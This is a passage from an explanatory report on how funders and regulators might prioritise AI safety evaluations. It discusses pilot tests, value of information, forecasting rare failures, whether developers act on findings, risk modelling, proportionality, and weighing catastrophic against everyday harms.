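The chance of harm is often the hardest term to estimate. A neglected use can then stay neglected, because showing that it deserves a test requires the failure rate that the test would provide.

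A small pilot test can often break this circle, because the chance of harm depends on several steps. The 1 in 1,000 for medication advice might mean that 1 in 10 answers is dangerous, 1 in 10 people who get a dangerous answer follow it, and 1 in 10 of those people come to harm. Researchers would have to track thousands of patients to observe the final rate directly, but they could measure the first step with about 100 questions. If 1 in 10 answers is dangerous, the chance of finding none among 100 is less than 1 in 30,000. The Hausa study needed only twelve questions in each language to show that small models were failing. Finding out how many people follow the advice takes other methods, such as interviews with patients.

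#### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a funder has $500,000 for one full test and thinks the chance of harm from medication advice is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A full test of medication advice would prevent 600 units of harm in the first case and 6 in the second, or 303 on average. The funder's next-best project would prevent 150, so without more information it should choose the medication test.

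Suppose a $20,000 pilot would reveal the true rate. If the rate is high, the funder runs the full test and prevents 600 units. If it is low, the funder switches to the other project and prevents 150. The pilot raises the average number of units prevented from 303 to 375, a gain of 72 units for $20,000, or 3,600 per million dollars. That is three times as many per dollar as the full test prevents when the danger is real.

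Those 72 units are the pilot's value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as the amount by which a piece of information would reduce expected losses if a person made the best possible use of it. This value can never be negative, since a person can always ignore the information. It is an upper limit on the actual benefit, because people misread results. For example, a funder that took a 20-question pilot that found no problems as proof of safety could do worse than one with no pilot.

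Information that changes no decision has no value in this sense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a hospital's model may predict patients' risks much better without improving their health if the same people get treated as before. In the funder's case, if the next-best project prevented only 5 units, the funder would run the medication test whatever the pilot showed, so it should skip the pilot and save the $20,000.

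#### Failures too rare for a small test

Small pilots are bad at detecting rare failures. If a model gives 300 safe answers in a row, we can only be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. A product that answers millions of questions could still harm many people at that rate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate rarer failures from small samples. They estimated each question's probability of producing a bad answer, rather than recording whether it produced one in a single try. A question that nearly always gets a safe answer may still have, say, a 1 in 500 chance of a bad one. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of questions grows, so they could extrapolate from the ten riskiest questions in a small set to a much larger set.

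Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. The method assumes that the test questions resemble what people really ask, so it can't detect a problem with Hausa if every question is in English.

Developers can get more realistic test questions from their own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing personal details, and having the new model write the next reply. The developer then checks the replies for misbehaviour and forecasts how often it will happen after release. The developer can later check how good its tests are by comparing the forecast with what users experienced.

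This method should work best for uses that are already common. If few people have used the product in a particular language, there will be few conversations to draw on, and people who got poor answers may have stopped asking. Outsiders usually can't use the method on a company's product because they don't have the conversations.

### How the value of another test falls

A ranking shows only where the next test should go. Suppose the first test of medication advice has a 0.6 chance of finding something new, and each later test has half the chance of the one before. The first is worth 1,200 per million dollars, the second 600, the third 300 and the fourth 150. The third is about level with the catastrophe's average of 303, so at that point the funder should consider both. Later tests are worth even less if fixes made after the earlier ones have already removed some of the harm.

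The decline may not start immediately. The first test in a language includes the cost of finding clinicians, translating questions and writing marking rules, and later tests can reuse some of this work. A second test may also be needed to check that a fix worked. A funder that paid for only one test of each neglected use would probably waste some of the money.

*From More to Better* (2026), on how companies use experiments and evaluations in product decisions, notes that each new evaluation makes the results as a whole harder to interpret. It recommends giving each one a clear role. A test of one debugging task might only help developers fix a weakness, while failing a test for a rare but very damaging problem might be enough to stop a release, even if the product has improved on average. Whether an ordinary weakness should block release depends on how often users encounter it and how serious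 it is, the same quantities that determine expected harm.

### Whether companies act on findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, found limited support in the public record for assuming that a developer will act on a serious finding. Its four authors collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that might reveal a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

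Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

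If, for all three tests in the example, we took the remaining 14% as the chance that a finding changes a decision, medication advice would still rank first. Its value would be 840, compared with 3.5 for coding and about 2 to 168 for the catastrophe.

The true chance could be higher than 14%, because companies may fix faults without announcing the fix or crediting whoever found the fault. It could also be lower, because a company may credit an outsider for a change it was going to make anyway. The figure is also weak evidence about evaluations of medication advice in Hausa, because the Belfer Center study covers frontier models and the hazards their developers have promised to watch for, whereas the people who could act on the Hausa results include clinics and health ministries that choose which models to use.

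Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason why findings may have little effect. In *Measuring what Matters* (not the review of 445 benchmarks with the same name), they examined 791 measures that researchers had proposed for checking whether AI systems follow ethical principles. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The papers proposing the measures seldom explained how a measure related to harm that users experience, or what score should lead someone to change the system. Without an agreed threshold, a company that receives a fairness score of 0.7 can easily decide that 0.7 is acceptable.

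Ranking tests by the chance of action lets a developer known to ignore bad results escape scrutiny, because tests of its models will fall down the list. A funder can avoid this by choosing tests for a different audience, such as regulators or large customers. It could also pay for a campaign for a legal duty to respond to findings. This might prevent more harm than another benchmark, because doubling the chance of action doubles the value of every test that depends on it. The Belfer researchers favour formal rules on response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

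### Modelling the steps that lead to harm

The example uses one number for each term, but real estimates need ranges and reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to produce such estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a Paris research organisation, wrote it and have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

They first choose a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the type of attack. They then divide it into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Here is an invented case without AI:

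100 groups × 10 attempts × 2% success × $1 million = $20 million a year

Next, experts estimate how AI would change each quantity. They might be asked, for example, how likely a criminal group is to succeed using a model that can solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. If they decide that the success rate would rise from 2% to 3%, AI adds $10 million a year to the expected harm. A computer then draws many combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

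The spread also helps evaluators choose the next test. Suppose the number of attempts could be from 8 to 12, and the success rate from 0.5% to 8%. Varying the attempts moves the total between $16 million and $24 million, while varying the success rate moves it between $5 million and $80 million. Evaluators should therefore study the success rate first. Murray and colleagues recommend running the tests that could most change the estimate of risk. This rule works only if the estimate affects a decision. If a company would release its model at either $5 million or $80 million, measuring the success rate more precisely would not prevent any harm.

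To test their review process, they secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before showing all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests the expert was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

With this method, a single model can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. The method also probably underestimates risks dominated by a few extreme events, which the researchers think should have separate models. They don't claim it covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

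The method is also harder to apply to neglected uses. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks that the research community has accepted, which they judge partly by citations and places on influential leaderboards, and drug advice in Hausa has no such benchmark. The method is therefore better for choosing between two tests of hacking than for comparing hacking with a use that hardly anyone has tested. Estimating each step separately would still work for medication advice, with pilot tests in place of accepted benchmarks.

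### Starting with the cheapest adequate test

Regulators face a related problem when they decide how much testing to demand. EU law requires their demands to be proportionate, and in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain what this could mean for AI. Several of them work at the EU AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

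A proportionate test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about the risk, which depends on whether it is realistic, can detect meaningful differences between models, concerns the specific risk, and follows good measurement practice. It is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information. Burden includes money, computing time and staff, as well as interference with the company's business or access to sensitive parts of the model.

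They apply these conditions to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model a lot of help, such as the code that contains the flaw. If a model fails even with this help, it would probably fail in a real attack too. If it succeeds, the regulator can move on to BountyBench, which is more realistic and takes more work to set up, and then perhaps to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and seems to cost the most. Each is the cheapest way to answer some questions, so all three can be necessary.

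Evaluators have to interpret a simple first test of advice to the public in the opposite way from a test of dangerous abilities. Failure on an easy hacking task is reassuring, though success seldom shows that a model is dangerous. When a model advises the public, a wrong answer to an easy question about tuberculosis drugs is alarming. If it answers the easy questions correctly, evaluators still need to try harder ones before they can call it safe.

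Mougan and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a good measure of how informative a test is, so regulators must still use judgement. Their approach also compares different tests of one risk and offers no method for dividing money between risks. The EU's precautionary principle may conflict with a ranking by value per dollar, because a regulator following the principle would tend to keep testing until confident about a risk, while a funder following the ranking would stop as soon as the money for the next test could prevent more harm elsewhere.

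### Ranking with only an order of severity

People often agree that one harm is worse than another but not on how many times worse. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ranking that needs only the order of severity. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group it affected.

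They rank nine groups, with artists at the bottom and vulnerable groups, the public sector and the general public at the top. Each type of harm then gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to the average rank of the people it affected. An annotation about artists counts as 1/18 (0.06), one about users, who are sixth from the bottom, as 11/18 (0.61), and one about the general public as 17/18 (0.94). A type of harm that fell half on users and half on the general public would score 0.78.

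Political and economic harm came first with 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73 and financial harm came last with 0.51. When the researchers swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms hardly changed, so small disagreements about the order of the groups don't matter much. Large disagreements do matter, because physical harm could score anything from 0.13 to 0.86 across all possible orders.

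More seriously, this order ranks harms by who is hurt, not by how badly, so the death of an artist would score far below a nuisance to the general public. Vei and colleagues chose the order only as an illustration, and their method also lets people rank the incidents directly, which seems much better. Even then, the score uses only each group's share and ignores the number of incidents, so a type of harm with ten incidents can outrank one with ten thousand.

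Ranking harms from least to most severe is useful for a first sorting, or when one harm is both more common and more severe than another. But it can't show whether a thousand damaging errors in code are worse than a hundred harmed patients. That comparison requires a numerical estimate of how severe each harm is, even if it is very rough.

### Catastrophic and everyday harms

The chance and severity of a catastrophe are the hardest numbers to agree on. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming organisations and governments took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%. Assuming governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective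 efforts, that estimate fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. Forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Spread over five years, those are roughly 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,400 a year, while the experts' 21.5% over five years is nearly 1 in 20 a year. The different definitions probably explain much of this gap. A funder should therefore take the probability and the severity from the same source, because combining the 21.5% with a severity of 800 million deaths would greatly exaggerate the risk.

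The experts' figures may also be too high. They had to divide their probability among five levels of severity, and people who do this may be reluctant to give any level a probability near zero. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. The order of the risks is also uncertain, since the average severity of the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

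#### The case for putting catastrophes first

A large enough severity outweighs almost everything else in the formula. If the catastrophe in the example were 100 times as bad, perhaps because it also prevented future generations from being born, its test would be worth 600 to 60,000 per million dollars. It would rank above the medication test unless the yearly chance of the catastrophe were below 1 in 50,000.

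A company can correct bad medication advice after the first complaints, but people may have no chance to correct the cause of a catastrophe afterwards. This is another reason that testing in advance is more valuable for catastrophes than the formula suggests. The argument is weaker when catastrophes are compared with everyday harms that nobody notices, because nobody complains about those.

#### The case for putting everyday harms first

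Evaluators can check estimates of everyday harm. A funder could find out within months that it was wrong about medication advice and move its money, but it might never learn that it was wrong about a catastrophe. When no one can check an estimate, donors may also choose whichever figure supports what they already wanted to fund.

Testing everyday uses may also reveal more, because fewer people have tested them. In the example, the catastrophe has far more expected harm than medication advice at the top of its range, but the medication test still prevents more harm per dollar.

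The two sides could agree on the formula and still rank the tests differently, because they disagree about the yearly chance of catastrophe, the weight of future generations, and how much the next specialist test would find. Better evidence is most likely to help with the last, and funders could gather it by recording how often new tests for catastrophic risk find something that earlier ones missed. If nearly all new tests did, the case for funding more would be strong.

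The two kinds of test also conflict less in practice than in theory, because they compete for money more than for people. A test in Hausa needs nurses and translators, so it is unlikely to draw staff away from biosecurity. The medication test in the example costs a tenth as much as the other.

Some risks belong to both groups. False information was one of the five most severe risks in the expert study, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, and a model can misinform millions of people through individual conversations. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns, but only 20th by severity when people with relevant expertise rated it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

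### Rights, unequal harm and missing incidents

Adding up harm can let small losses to many people outweigh serious wrongs to a few. Suppose one faulty system takes benefits from 500 families, with a severity of 100 each, and another wastes a little time for 100 million people, with a severity of 0.001 each. The totals are 50,000 and 100,000, so the wasted time ranks first. Many people would reject this result, especially when a government is responsible. In a Dutch case that Vei and colleagues cite, a system wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud.

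A funder or regulator can respond by setting a minimum level of protection for some rights, separate from the expected-harm ranking. Every system that can take away someone's liberty, home or income would need a basic test before use, whatever its rank, and the ranking would determine only how the remaining money is spent. This can work if the list of protected rights is short. If the list covers every serious harm, the basic tests may use up the whole budget, and someone will have to rank them too.

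The sum also gives harm the same weight no matter who suffers it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing those risks. A funder could give extra weight to harm that falls on people who are poor or have no alternative. Doubling the weight for medication advice would raise its value from 1,200 to 2,400.

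Fairness weights are political choices, so a funder should publish the ranking with and without them so that others can see their effect. It should also avoid counting the same disadvantage twice. If a patient without a doctor suffers more from the same wrong answer, an estimate of 5 may already include that extra harm. A fairness weight is based on the separate judgment that an equal injury matters more when it happens to her.

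Biased records of past incidents are harder to correct. Vei and colleagues note that the OECD's incident monitor relies mostly on software that reads news articles, and that editors of another collection, the AI Incident Database, often disagree about the severity of the same incident. When Vei and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the annotations in their own data, the types of harm ranked highest and lowest stayed the same. But the gaps in real collections are not random, because incidents are more likely to be missing if they happened where there are few journalists, were reported in languages that the editors don't read, or affected people who never learned that AI was involved.

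A funder that ranks countries by reported harms can get the order wrong when reporting rates differ. Suppose 1 in 5 harms from medication advice reaches a database in the United States, but only 1 in 500 does in Nigeria. Twenty American reports would then represent 100 harms, while one Nigerian report would represent 500.

Incident reports are still good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and they can suggest what to test. To estimate how often it happens, funders need samples that don't depend on someone reporting it. Developers could have clinicians check a random selection of health conversations in each language. Clinics in a few regions could also ask every patient who stopped treatment early where the advice came from.
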